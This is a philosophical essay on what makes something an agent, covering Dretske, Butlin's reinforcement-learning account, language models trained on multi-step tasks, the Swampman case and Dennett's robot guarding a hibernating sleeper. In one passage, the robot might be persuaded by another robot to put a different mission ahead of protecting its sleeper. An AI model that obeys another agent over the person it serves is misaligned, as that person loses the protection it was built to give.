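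The comparison leaves out inheritance. The moth got its ears from the moths that survived, whereas Rob did not get his taste for martinis from my earlier friends. The philosopher Karen Neander argues that selection is therefore a cause of an individual's traits. An ear takes many small modifications to build, and by making the early ones common, selection makes it far more likely that some later moth will be born with all of them. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* defends the opposite view, that mutations cause the modifications and selection only makes them persist. Neander seems to be right, at least about complicated organs. Without selection, hardly any moth would have had such an ear, so it is strange to say that selection doesn't help explain why this one does.

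Even if Dretske is right about selection, his answer does not rule out designed systems. An engineer wires up a particular thermostat because its strip bends with the temperature, and this explanation is about an individual and appeals to what the strip indicates. Lockery and Stich give this example, adding that it is not terribly interesting as a model of the mind because a person with beliefs and goals did the structuring. To exclude the thermostat, Dretske has to say that its functions belong to the engineer, and that argument depends on whose goals are involved rather than on learning.

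Design could also do nearly everything and leave little to learning. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial? (1993)* distinguishes between acquiring a new internal state and having an existing state become a representation. A maker could give a machine states that are bound to become representations, with predictable effects, once the machine starts to interact with the world. If agency could arise that way, it would not require a long period of learning.

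Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, disputes the reason for requiring a history. If we became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, he argues, we would still readily explain what they did by their reasons, such as that they opened the window because they wanted fresh air. He also objects that, in Dretske's theory, a state's function of indicating something comes too late to explain why the state controls behaviour. The state gets that function only when it has come to control behaviour because of what it indicates. It came to control the bird's behaviour because it correlated with pellets while the bird was learning.

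The timing objection is serious because Dretske required learning so that meaning could help explain behaviour. He can reply that the earlier correlation later gives the state its meaning and that this is close enough, which may be true for a bird. Ludwig also points out that a human belief has no standard effect. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they think and want, so there is no single movement that learning recruited the belief to cause. Lockery and Stich likewise conclude that Dretske found a useful notion of representation for animal psychology but a poor model of human thought. The animal case matters most for minimal agency.

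### Learning what leads to what

Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks Dretske asks for too little. His counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. During training, AlexNet receives a picture and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 labels. A training procedure then compares the result with the correct label and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another, to make the correct label more probable. This method is called supervised learning, and its feedback specifies the right answer.

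After AlexNet has trained on enough pictures, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pandas and causes the network to answer "panda". Training preserves the link between the pattern and the answer because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions. But it only labels pictures, and Butlin finds it unnatural to call it an agent.

He compares AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari games as well as people do. DQN receives the screen's pixels and the game score, and chooses among the moves open to a human player. It is trained by reinforcement learning, so its feedback is a reward based on how the score changed, and it is never told which move was right. Its moves also affect the input it receives next, whereas AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture follows.

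This makes DQN's problem harder, because a move that earns nothing may be the only way to get points later. Suppose picking up a key scores zero, but the key opens a chest worth 10 points. DQN has to learn to pick up the key in order to open the chest.

DQN does this by estimating how much reward will follow from each action in each state, written Q(s, a). After each move it calculates the temporal-difference error:

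R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The first two terms together are a new estimate of what the action was worth, and the last term is the old estimate. The system then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one, and the learning rate sets how far.

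Suppose that in the game with the key, the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, every estimate starts at zero, and the game ends when the chest opens. On the first pass, picking up the key earns nothing and leads to a state whose estimated value is zero, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Opening the chest earns 10, so the error is 10 − 0 = 10, and the estimate for opening it rises by half of that, to 5.

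On the second pass, picking up the key still earns nothing, but it now leads to a state in which the best action has an estimated value of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for picking up the key rises by half of that, to 2.25. With more practice, the estimates approach 9 for the key and 10 for the chest. If the player could instead take a coin worth 3 points and end the game, the system would at first choose the coin and later learn to leave it.

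Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and includes it in his definition of agency. An agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, and it must do so because of a process that includes learning. Information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence this process. The process must also have the function of promoting some kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

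Several systems that resemble agents fail this test. Butlin excludes a robot whose programmer gave it an efficient route through a maze, because it has learned nothing. He also excludes systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever does not change the situation the system faces next. A system does qualify if it learns a model of its environment and uses it to look several steps ahead.

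Dretske's own bird becomes a less clear case. The bird he describes faces a single-step problem, in which pecking at red brings food. This is closer to the slot machines than to the key and the chest. Butlin can still count the bird as an agent if its way of learning also handles longer sequences. He has some support for this. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2024) reports that the mainstream view in the psychology and neuroscience of agency treats humans and other animals as reinforcement learners.

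His revision also makes Dennett's objection harder to answer. Butlin accepts that a very simple method, Monte Carlo control, is enough for agency. The system plays many times, averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, and shifts towards the actions with the best averages. It does not represent which states its actions lead to. Natural selection can achieve something similar. A digger wasp digs a burrow, stocks it with prey and lays an egg there. The burrow is useless until the later steps succeed, and selection preserved the digging because of the offspring that eventually followed. Engineers can do the same with a game-playing network by making thousands of random variants, keeping the highest scorers, and repeating the process with variants of those. No single network learns anything, but the final one collects keys because doing so led to points for earlier networks.

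Butlin could reply that a learner stores information about what followed its actions and uses it to change itself, while the wasp does not. This difference is real, but it is a small one with which to separate agents from everything else. He also writes that having a goal requires "a history of learning or selection of a particular kind", which seems to leave open whether selection without learning could be enough. He leaves testing the proposal on living things to later work, and would count it as evidence in his favour if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not.

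### Frozen systems and supervised copies

Engineers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough, then run it with fixed settings. If an agent is a system that can learn what leads to what, an untrained network is an agent but a trained one with fixed settings is not. Butlin prefers to start by defining actions by the process that causes them. On this approach, a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after its settings are fixed.

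A person with severe amnesia who can no longer learn new skills can still make tea, and does so in order to drink it. Losing the ability to learn therefore does not seem to take away the ability to act.

Butlin's claim that a supervised copy of DQN is not an agent, even though it makes the same moves, is much more contentious. The copy learned to match recordings of DQN's play, and its training did not depend on what its own moves led to. The fact that picking up the key leads to points explains the copy's behaviour only by explaining why DQN played as it did in the recordings.

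The best argument for his verdict is that the copy would learn the original's mistakes. Suppose the original DQN had a bad habit of jumping into a certain pit and never unlearned it. Training would teach the copy to jump into the pit too, and would correct it if it jumped over. In selected-effects terms, the copy's settings are there because they matched the recordings, so their function is to match the recordings. If their function is not to score points, it is hard to say that scoring points is the copy's goal.

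But DQN itself raises a problem about copying. Developers usually train a network once and then load its weights onto other machines. Butlin says his claims apply to particular implementations, not algorithms. Taken strictly, this would mean that a second computer running DQN's weights has never learned anything and is not an agent, and the same would be true of most AI systems in use. The sensible response is to let the second computer inherit the first one's history, as with copied robot settings. Yet the second computer and the supervised copy both pick up the key because an earlier machine learned that this led to points. They differ in that one received copied weights and the other was trained on examples, which seems a weak reason to call only one of them an agent.

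Butlin's verdict could also look better than it is because of an internal difference between DQN and the copy. DQN calculates how much reward to expect from each move, while a copy that only learned to name the move might not. If the engineers also trained the copy to reproduce DQN's estimates, and by a fluke it ended up with exactly the same weights, Butlin would still have to say that only the original is an agent. The verdict would no longer help anyone understand what either machine is doing or will do next, because it would reflect only how the machines were made.

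Some copies might count as agents by Butlin's own standards. He concludes that an agent's dispositions must arise from learning "or reasoning" that is sensitive to instrumental value. If a network learned to imitate a player that plans ahead by coming to plan ahead itself, its own reasoning would be sensitive to which actions lead to which outcomes. The verdict that copies are not agents is therefore most plausible for a copy that has merely learned which move goes with which screen. It is hard to believe about a copy that works the way the original does, unless one already thinks that agency requires the right past.

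### Language models since 2022

Butlin applied his view to the large language models of 2022, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Developers used supervised learning to train the basic versions to predict the next word of existing text, which in effect taught them to copy the people who wrote it. The feedback supplied the correct word, and the model's guess had no effect on the text that came next, so the model could not learn to choose one word to make a later one possible. Butlin concluded that these models were not agents.

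He pointed out that when people use such a model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so the ability to take later words into account would be useful even though training had not taught it. He said his verdict would change for a chatbot that could predict how a user would respond, evaluate the states the conversation might reach, and choose its words accordingly, because it would then be taking instrumental actions.

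A forum post, *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, independently makes much the same distinction. Agents take intermediate steps they do not value for their own sake, while a pure predictor has no apparent incentive to develop abilities that span more than one prediction. In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also judged that language models were not yet agents. They suggested that combining a system that keeps a memory of its past with modules for carrying out tasks might produce an agent.

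Training has changed since then. Developers still train language models on prediction first, but they now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. To fix a fault in a program, for example, a model may search the files, open one, edit it and run the tests, and it receives a reward if the tests pass. Opening the right file earns no reward in itself. It is useful because it makes the edit possible, just as the key is useful because of the chest. The model's outputs affect its later inputs, and the training promotes success over the whole episode. A language model trained this way is an agent by Butlin's 2022 definition.

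Usage has moved in the same direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems into agents that assist and agents that interact. But the name is weak evidence, because researchers in reinforcement learning called their systems agents long before anyone had argued that they were. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, another forum post, objects that this habit assumes the conclusion, and recommends the neutral word "policy" for whatever the training produces. Butlin at least argues for the connection. Someone who rejects his historical premise can instead study a system's behaviour and internal representations, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does.

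The new training also weakens Hattiangadi's objection that language models reproduce statistical patterns in text. The objection fairly describes what models learn from predicting text, but it doesn't explain well why a model runs the tests before reporting that a program is fixed, if the model does so because this was rewarded in training.

Butlin's view gives mixed results for these models because they were trained both to predict text and to earn reward. A polite opening phrase may come entirely from prediction, while the habit of checking the tests may come from reward. On his account, checking the tests is then an action but the phrase may not be, although both appear in the same reply and a reader could not tell from the text that they differ in this way.

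Developers now often make supervised copies by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, a practice called distillation. If the large model learned by reinforcement to fix programs and the small one learned only from its transcripts, then on Butlin's account the first is an agent and the second is not, even when they fix the same fault by the same steps. However, developers often keep only the transcripts in which the large model succeeded. The small model still learns by matching examples, but those examples were selected for success in the task, so its training was sensitive to instrumental value at the level of whole transcripts.

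## Exact duplicates without a past: the Swampman objection

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagines lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

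Davidson's own conclusion supports theories that require a past, though philosophers now use the story mostly against them. In the passage Ruth Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds* (1996), he says that the replica can't recognise his friends because it "never cognized anything in the first place". He also doesn't see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts. Since Davidson held that intentional action requires beliefs and desires, it follows that Swampman does not act intentionally, even when it opens the front door.

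Millikan had published a similar story in 1984, in which a cosmic accident produces your exact double. She also concluded that the double would have no beliefs or intentions, but because it had no evolutionary history, whereas Davidson's reason was that the replica had never interacted with the world. Swampman can start to interact with the world as soon as he leaves the swamp, but he can never acquire an evolutionary history.

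### The argument and its premises

The objection to historical accounts of agency goes like this:

1. Swampman behaves as Davidson would have behaved, and his parts work together in the same way.
2. Anything that behaves and works like that acts for reasons.
3. So Swampman acts for reasons, although he has no past.
4. So a thing can be an agent without a past.

The first premise looks true by stipulation. *Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* argues that the story undermines itself, because Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. He would presumably seem to remember standing beside the tree and be startled to find himself where the tree was. But the premise only requires the two to respond alike to the same circumstances, and Davidson would have been just as startled if something had moved him there instantly.

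The premise needs careful wording because many ordinary descriptions of behaviour imply a history. "Going home", for example, describes what Davidson does but not what Swampman does, since Swampman has never seen the house before. It is safer to say that Swampman wades towards the dry bank, steps over the roots in his way, and goes round a fallen branch.

The dispute is about the second premise, which even its opponents find strongly intuitive. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, grants that it would seem odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water or the attractions of the bank. But anyone who holds a historical account already rejects the premise, so appealing to intuition only restates the disagreement.

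### A man without a species

Millikan first replies that Swampman falls outside the subject matter of human psychology. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs get their genes from common ancestors and selection weeds out most harmful changes. Millikan calls such a group a real kind, meaning that its members are alike for a good reason, so what we learn from a few usually holds for the rest. Humans are a real kind because of their shared history. Davidson and Swampman form another real kind, because they have the same inner structure. But the only real kind that includes both Swampman and you is the one that includes every physical object.

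Millikan uses the example of salivation. Humans generally have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, and so Swampman probably does too. Millikan accepts this inference but says it holds only as a matter of logic, because Swampman is a copy of Davidson in the story. No causal process connects Swampman's reflexes to those of humans in general, so no single empirical science could cover both.

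That may be right about psychology, but it doesn't settle whether Swampman is an agent. Millikan herself writes in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999) that if mental terms name roles that very different things could fill, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be different sciences. A Martian would not belong to the human kind either, but that alone wouldn't show that it couldn't act.

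Millikan's second reply bears more directly on agency. Swampman's organs have no selected-effects functions, so none of them works properly or improperly. His brain might make good soup for a cannibal, and thinking is no more its function than making soup is. She concludes that Swampman does not think at all, because an activity that "exists for no purpose at all" is not thinking.

An agent has to be able to fail. Suppose Swampman grabs a thin root to pull himself up the bank, the root snaps, and he tries a thicker one. The second attempt is good evidence of what the first was for, so we can call the first a failure without knowing anything about his ancestors. Millikan would answer that it is a failure only relative to an observer's interests. To defend that answer, she has to rule out every standard of success based on how Swampman works now, including the standard that some theorists derive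 from the way a body keeps itself alive.

### Fake water and chance swallows

Neander and Papineau defend historical theories of content, which hold that what a mental state is about depends on what selection shaped it to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, in Neander's theory, a state of the visual system represents red if selection favoured the system for going into that state in response to red. None of Swampman's states can meet this condition. According to Millikan, Neander also argued that biologists' definition of a species excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*, and that philosophers should not interfere with that definition. If intuition can't settle whether Swampman is human, it may not be able to settle whether his states represent anything either.

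Papineau compares representation with water. People first picked out water by its look and taste, and chemists later found that it is H2O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition would be fake water. Papineau argues that the everyday signs of representation similarly led us to systems that selection has shaped. Swampman has the signs but lacks the underlying nature, so in Papineau's view he "definitely wouldn't represent".

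The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that the two cases differ, because being H2O explains how a sample of water behaves, while a history of selection does not explain in the same way how a brain state works now. Swampman's brain states work just as well without one. Papineau replies that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain features keep occurring together, rather than how each instance works. Animals that represent their surroundings tend to recognise things under varied conditions, build complex representations out of simpler ones, and adjust their responses by learning. Similar selection pressures explain this pattern, but common descent doesn't, since sophisticated eyes alone evolved separately dozens of times.

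This explains the pattern well, but it is hard to see why it should settle every individual case. Another of Papineau's examples is the aerial insectivores, which include swallows, some bats and dragonflies. Selection gave them all acute senses and large beaks or mouths, and Papineau holds that nothing is an aerial insectivore unless such pressures shaped it. By this definition, a swallow that formed by chance would not be an aerial insectivore even if it spent the summer catching flies in mid-air, and most people would conclude that the definition is wrong.

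Papineau also concedes that history may not add much to our understanding of how representation operates today. So anyone who wants a concept of agency to explain what things do now can accept his account of why the pattern exists and still leave history out of the definition.

### Two laboratories

In *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, Richmond (2025) counts Dennett among those who find the Swampman story too ridiculous to bear on science. Millikan also makes fun of it. She reports that biologists laugh at Swampman because mixing the right ingredients doesn't produce large molecules such as haemoglobin, which need long chains of reactions in the right order. Physics may allow Davidson's decomposition to run in reverse, she says, but then Swampman would be running backwards too, and his lunch would eventually come out as fresh hamburgers.

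People's feelings about a creature as strange as Swampman are weak evidence. However, defenders of a historical account can't dismiss its implications for duplicates just because duplicates are unlikely. Richmond adds that scientists use ridiculous cases all the time. For example, researchers learn what makes toads strike at prey by showing them cardboard cut-outs, which resemble real prey much less than Swampman resembles Davidson.

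Richmond then imagines an experiment in which Swampman goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson to another, and neither team knows which man it has. Both teams test memory and navigation, scan the brain and build models that explain the results in terms of representations. Richmond can find no way in which Swampman's team would do worse, and concludes that such explanations do not rely on history. The argument removes one feature, history, to see whether the explanations still work, much as neuroscientists study a damaged brain to find out what the missing part did. Richmond does not assume that Swampman has representations, agreeing that this would beg the question.

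The experiment shows that a creature's history doesn't help explain how its abilities operate, but it doesn't quite show that history is no part of the concept of agency. Two laboratories would also fail to tell a genuine banknote from a perfect forgery, and the forgery still isn't money. We have an obvious reason to care where banknotes come from, since a currency would be worthless if anyone could print it. Historical theorists need a comparable reason to care where agents come from. Their main one is that without a history nothing would count as success or failure, and the example of the snapped root makes that doubtful.

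### Swampman's first morning

Butlin accepts that Swampman is not an agent at first, but on his account Swampman could become one within minutes. An action has to come from a process that includes learning what leads to what, and Swampman starts learning at once because he has a working adult brain. If a thin root snaps when he pulls on it and a thick one holds, he will tend to reach for thick roots. When he next pulls on one to get out of the water, that is at least a candidate for an action.

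Most of what Swampman does would take longer to qualify as agency. He never learned to walk or to speak English, so when he greets Davidson's friends that evening, his English owes almost nothing to his own experience. His ability to plan doesn't do much to make him an agent either. Butlin denies that a system is an agent merely because it can plan with a model of the world that a programmer supplied, and Swampman plans his route with a mental map that he has by luck.

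On Millikan's account, Swampman may never acquire biological functions, even by learning. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, she explains how something new in an individual can have a biological function. In her example, one identical twin plays the violin and has calluses on the fingertips, while the other plays the clarinet and has one on the thumb. The calluses protect different places, but they get their functions from the same inherited way of responding to wear. Similarly, what people learn gets its function from inherited capacities for learning. Swampman inherited nothing, so on this view his capacity to learn has no function from which what he learns could get one.

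On Butlin's account, agency begins gradually, which suits a baby or a network in training, since neither becomes an agent at one particular moment. It suits Swampman less well. A baby gains new abilities as it learns, but Swampman has an adult's abilities from the first second, so more and more of what he does would come to count as action while his competence stayed almost the same. Gradualness makes the verdict on Swampman milder, because he lacks agency only for a while, but not more believable.

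### What he is doing and what he is thinking about

Much of the debate concerns what Swampman's thoughts are about, which is a different question from whether he acts. Suppose he sees Elise, the sister of Davidson's wife, in the garden and takes her for the wife. Davidson would be mistaken if he did the same, because he would be thinking of the woman he married, but Swampman has never met either sister. One could say his thought is about whoever would normally trigger it, but Millikan asks which situations count as normal. A clever enough disguise would stop him from recognising the wife, and a lookalike who now lives in Australia would trigger the thought if she lived nearby. Millikan argues that only a history could settle which of these possibilities matter.

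Her argument is persuasive for thoughts about particular people, which Papineau also finds the easiest to deny to Swampman. But to get out of the water, Swampman needs only a state that varies with the position of the bank and guides his legs, and he has one. Philosophers disagree about whether a frog's visual state represents food or just something small, dark and moving, but they can say that the frog is hunting without settling this. The comparison is imperfect, because both sides in that dispute think the frog's state represents something, whereas historical theorists think Swampman's states represent nothing.

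How much the dispute about content matters for agency depends on how agency is defined. List requires states that represent how things are, so Swampman is not an agent by List's definition if a historical theory of content is true. The feedback definition of Rosenblueth and colleagues requires only signals from the goal, which Swampman gets as soon as he looks at the bank. Someone could consistently hold that he is heading for the bank but has no thoughts about it.

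### Copied software

Something can be new and still have a relevant history, which Swampman lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has ever wanted this before, so selection cannot have favoured this desire, but the concepts that make it up may have suitable histories. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan uses the example of a copying machine, whose general function is to match whatever is in the feeder. When someone puts in a new drawing, the machine acquires the function of producing that pattern, even if no copier has ever produced it before.

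A copied AI system is new in the same harmless way, because its weights come from the original's training. If that training had gone differently, the copy would have been different too. But nothing about Davidson explains Swampman, who would have been the same even if Davidson had lived a different life.

Historical theories can use this difference. In *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, Matthen identifies copying as the central idea in Millikan's account of functions. On that account, an item's function depends on the earlier items it copies and on why some copies survived while others did not. Developers supply both parts of such a history when they keep and copy the version that passes their tests and delete the others.

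Trained networks pose a different problem for Papineau. He says that if the actual world contained many swamp creatures, scientists could not have found that a history of selection is what all things that represent have in common. Natural selection did not shape image classifiers, yet they now recognise objects under varied conditions and build complex representations out of simpler ones. To keep his view, Papineau would have to count training as a kind of selection. He could do so, because he already allows that selection among neural connections within one brain may create functions.

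A true digital Swampman would be an untrained network whose random starting weights happened to match a trained network's exactly. For a billion weights of 16 random bits each, the chance would be one in 2 to the power of 16 billion, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. Smaller accidents do happen. A memory fault can change a single weight in a copied network, and the change might occasionally improve a robot's grip. A mutation can likewise give an animal a useful trait before selection has acted on it. Some critics of historical theories prefer such cases because they are real, but a defender can usually reply that the new trait gets its function from an older mechanism around it. Richmond prefers Swampman because Swampman has no older mechanisms.

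## Whether a designed thing has goals of its own

Nobody made Swampman, and for some philosophers that is the trouble with him. Robots raise the opposite worry. Somebody built them for a purpose, so whatever a robot seems to be after may really be what its builders are after. The argument from derived goals goes like this:

1. The makers of a designed thing put its goals there.
2. Goals that others put into a thing are not its own.
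3. An agent needs goals of its own.
4. So no designed thing is an agent.

Fulda reasons this way about missiles and thermostats. The argument differs from those that require learning or selection. Under it, a robot could have a history of any length and still lack goals of its own, because that history includes a person who had a plan for it.

The requirement that an agent have goals of its own is hard to reject. An alarm clock rings at seven because its owner wants to get up then, but that doesn't make the clock an agent. Most of the dispute is about whether a goal that someone else gave a thing can also be the thing's own.

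### From borrowed meanings to borrowed goals

The argument was at first about meaning. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use the word that way, so the word has derived intentionality. The shopper's thought about milk doesn't seem to get its meaning from anyone else, so it has original intentionality.

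The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who use it. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but produces sensible replies by following a rulebook for matching Chinese characters. Searle held that a computer running a program also follows rules without understanding. His argument does not depend on who built the computer, because if following rules is not enough for understanding, it is not enough in a machine that came together by chance either. *The Embodied Hijack*, which restates Searle's point, locates agency in how a system's capacities are organised and sustained, which a designed system could in principle get right.

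*Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) describes the matching claim about action, that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when the machine surprises the designer. This is sometimes called the problem of original agency. Berkich examines a version that the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981. Baker held that agents must be able to form intentions, which involves thinking "I shall do this". She thought no amount of programmed information could give a machine the first-person perspective that such a thought requires.

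Berkich replies that this standard is too demanding even for people. A caveman who stopped to think "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would probably not survive. Berkich also thinks that Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. It fits a wind-up toy car that runs on notched plastic discs, because the person who cuts the notches determines the car's route. But other machines take in information that no programmer supplied, learn by trial and error, or run programs that a computer produced by repeatedly mutating earlier programs and discarding the failures.

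Berkich uses a real example, the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control chose where a rover should go, and the rover mapped the ground, compared routes and picked one. Nobody on Earth had the goal of passing to the left of a particular rock. So not all of a machine's goals come from its makers, although a defender of the argument could reply that the rover went left only to get where mission control had sent it.

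In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the study of organisms. They argue that when machines appear to express agency, they reflect the agency of the people who made them. One of their reasons is that organisms come from earlier organisms, whereas things like flames arise spontaneously. Another is that what an organism does is inseparable from what it is made of, while software can run on different hardware. They also ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's action had succeeded.

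Descent from earlier organisms can't be a strict requirement for agency, because the first living things had no parents. If the first cells were agents, agency can begin without it. If agency came later, some change in how cells worked must have brought it about, and we need to explain that change. Even if the point about materials is right, it concerns what machines are made of rather than who made them.

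It is harder to say who judges success. The owner judges whether an alarm clock has succeeded, but when a rover detects that it has strayed from its route and corrects its course, part of the judging happens in the rover. Soto and Sonnenschein could reply that engineers wrote the standard the rover applies. That returns us to the original question of whether a standard that came from someone else can be one's own.

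A biological view of agency can include some things that people make. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees that present machines work towards goals that people assign, but argues that machines that drew energy from their surroundings and built their own replacements could become agents in the full biological sense, whether or not engineers intended this.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

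Dennett replies to the argument in his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. He starts with a device that accepts quarters in an American drinks machine. If the device accepts a metal slug, we say it made a mistake, but only because the owner wants quarters. Suppose someone ships the device to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same weight, size and metal as a quarter. If the new owner wants it to detect quarter-balboas, accepting a US quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed. Dennett's opponents can agree with this, since it is a standard example of derived meaning.

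Dennett then asks the reader to design something far more complicated. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You could install the capsule somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through the site. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move out of danger and look for new sources of energy.

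You will be unconscious, so the robot will need senses and will have to make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, their robots will compete with yours for fuel, and yours will need to work out when to cooperate and with whom. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century. Some may be bad for you, because another robot might persuade yours to put a different mission ahead of protecting you.

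Dennett's opponents say the robot's planning and deciding are only "as if", because an engineer built it to keep the sleeper alive. Dennett points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins described living things in much the same way, as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't see danger coming or run from it, but the bodies they help build can. Organisms can also come to want things that do nothing for their genes, as people do when they use contraception. If the robot's goals are merely derived from the sleeper, then by the same reasoning ours are merely derived from our genes.

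Dennett accepts that human intentionality is derived, though he holds that it is real. He says a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. In his view, if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, which has no mind. He also accepts that there may be no fact about what a thought really means when the evidence supports two readings equally well.

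One can use the robot example against the argument from derived goals without going as far as Dennett. People clearly have goals of their own, so if the argument that the robot has none would also apply to people, the argument is flawed. The flaw is most likely the claim that goals others put into a thing are not its own.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed the comparison of genes and people to the sleeper and the robot, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But a critic can accept all the biology and still deny that genes are related to people as the sleeper is to the robot.

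### Whether natural selection lends anything

Genes, unlike engineers, have no goals to pass on. Dennett admitted that it looks embarrassing to derive real purposes from metaphorical ones. Searle thought this was a deep mistake, because Darwin's great achievement was to remove purpose from the explanation of living things. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) adds that even if people are born with some knowledge, it does not consist of representations that genes use. A shopping list gets its meaning from the people who use it, but genes don't use anyone's thoughts in that way.

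Dennett answers that natural selection responds to reasons without representing them. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, and nothing had to think that pumping blood was useful. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), Dennett discusses a critic's 1868 complaint that Darwin's theory allows a beautiful machine to come about without anyone knowing how to make it. The critic considered this absurd, but Dennett thinks it is exactly what Darwin discovered.

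Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, finds another difference between selection and design. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to give the corkscrew its function. But selection acted on my ancestors' hearts, so it gives my heart a function only if mine is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay argues that Dennett cannot say what makes it the same type:

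- Shape is no guide, because fish and crocodile hearts have different numbers of chambers, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Common descent is no guide either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share an origin but are different types of limb.
- Sorting hearts by their function would assume what Dennett is trying to explain.

Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that ours is not, but adds that this doesn't show that computers can't think. It also doesn't show that they lack goals, because having a function, as a corkscrew does, differs from having a goal. The designer's work also explains less of what some machines do than of what others do. Developers who train a network by reinforcement choose the reward, but they usually don't know in advance how the network will get it.

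The critics seem to be right that natural selection has no goals to pass on to organisms. But this doesn't show that designed things lack goals of their own. Suppose chemists built a honeybee from scratch because they wanted it to collect nectar, and it did so exactly as wild bees do. If the wild bee has goals of its own and the built one doesn't, the built bee lacks them only because somebody wanted it to have them. It is hard to see why a maker's wish should have that effect. Many religious people believe that God made humans for a purpose, and they don't conclude that humans have no goals of their own.

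A defender could say that the built bee lacks something else, such as a history of selection. But then the chemists' plans would not be the problem, and the defender would have to ask whether some designed things have the right kind of history, as trained networks might. Anyone who thinks that goals come from a system's activity in keeping itself going would face a similar question, since a designed system might be able to do that too.

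### Where a goal came from, whom it serves and who can change it

The argument is appealing partly because "its own" can refer to a goal's source, the party that benefits from it, or the party that controls it. In machines these are often the same, but they don't have to be.

| Goal | Where it came from | Whom it mainly serves | Who can change it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A honeybee's goal of driving off an intruder | Natural selection | The rest of the hive | Nobody, in practice |
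| A sheepdog's goal of keeping the flock together | Breeders and a trainer | The farmer | The trainer, to some extent |
| A Mars rover's goal of reaching a site | Mission control | Scientists on Earth | Mission control |
| The sleeper's robot's goal of finding energy | The engineer | The sleeper | Perhaps the robot itself |

A goal can be a thing's own even if it came from something else or benefits something else. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so defending the hive doesn't benefit the bee, but it is still the bee's goal. A child brought up to love music got that goal from her parents, but she may practise for hours after they have lost interest.

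Outside control is a more plausible reason to doubt that a designed thing's goals are its own, but it doesn't show that its current goals belong to someone else. Mission control can send a rover a new destination tomorrow, and the rover can't object. But if a surgeon secretly installed a switch that could change what you want, and never used it, your wants would be just as much yours as before. Outside control does matter a great deal to how free someone is, and perhaps to whether engineered values excuse what they do.

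People who use the argument often move without noticing from the fact that engineers gave a machine its goals to the facts that it serves its owners and that they can reprogram it, and then conclude that it has no goals at all. That conclusion requires the stronger claim that the machine has a goal only in the sense that its makers or users have it. This is true of the alarm clock, but it doesn't follow from any of the facts about source, benefit or control.

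One way to test the stronger claim is to remove the makers and users. The clock's ringing at seven is no longer a success if nobody wants to get up. Now suppose that the sleeper dies in 2100 and everyone else who knew about the project is dead too. The robot keeps looking for energy. When one source runs out, it searches for another, and when a route is blocked, it goes around. An observer who knew nothing of the sleeper would still have to attribute to the robot the goal of finding energy to make sense of its behavior. The engineer gave the robot this goal, but the goal no longer depends on what anyone else wants.

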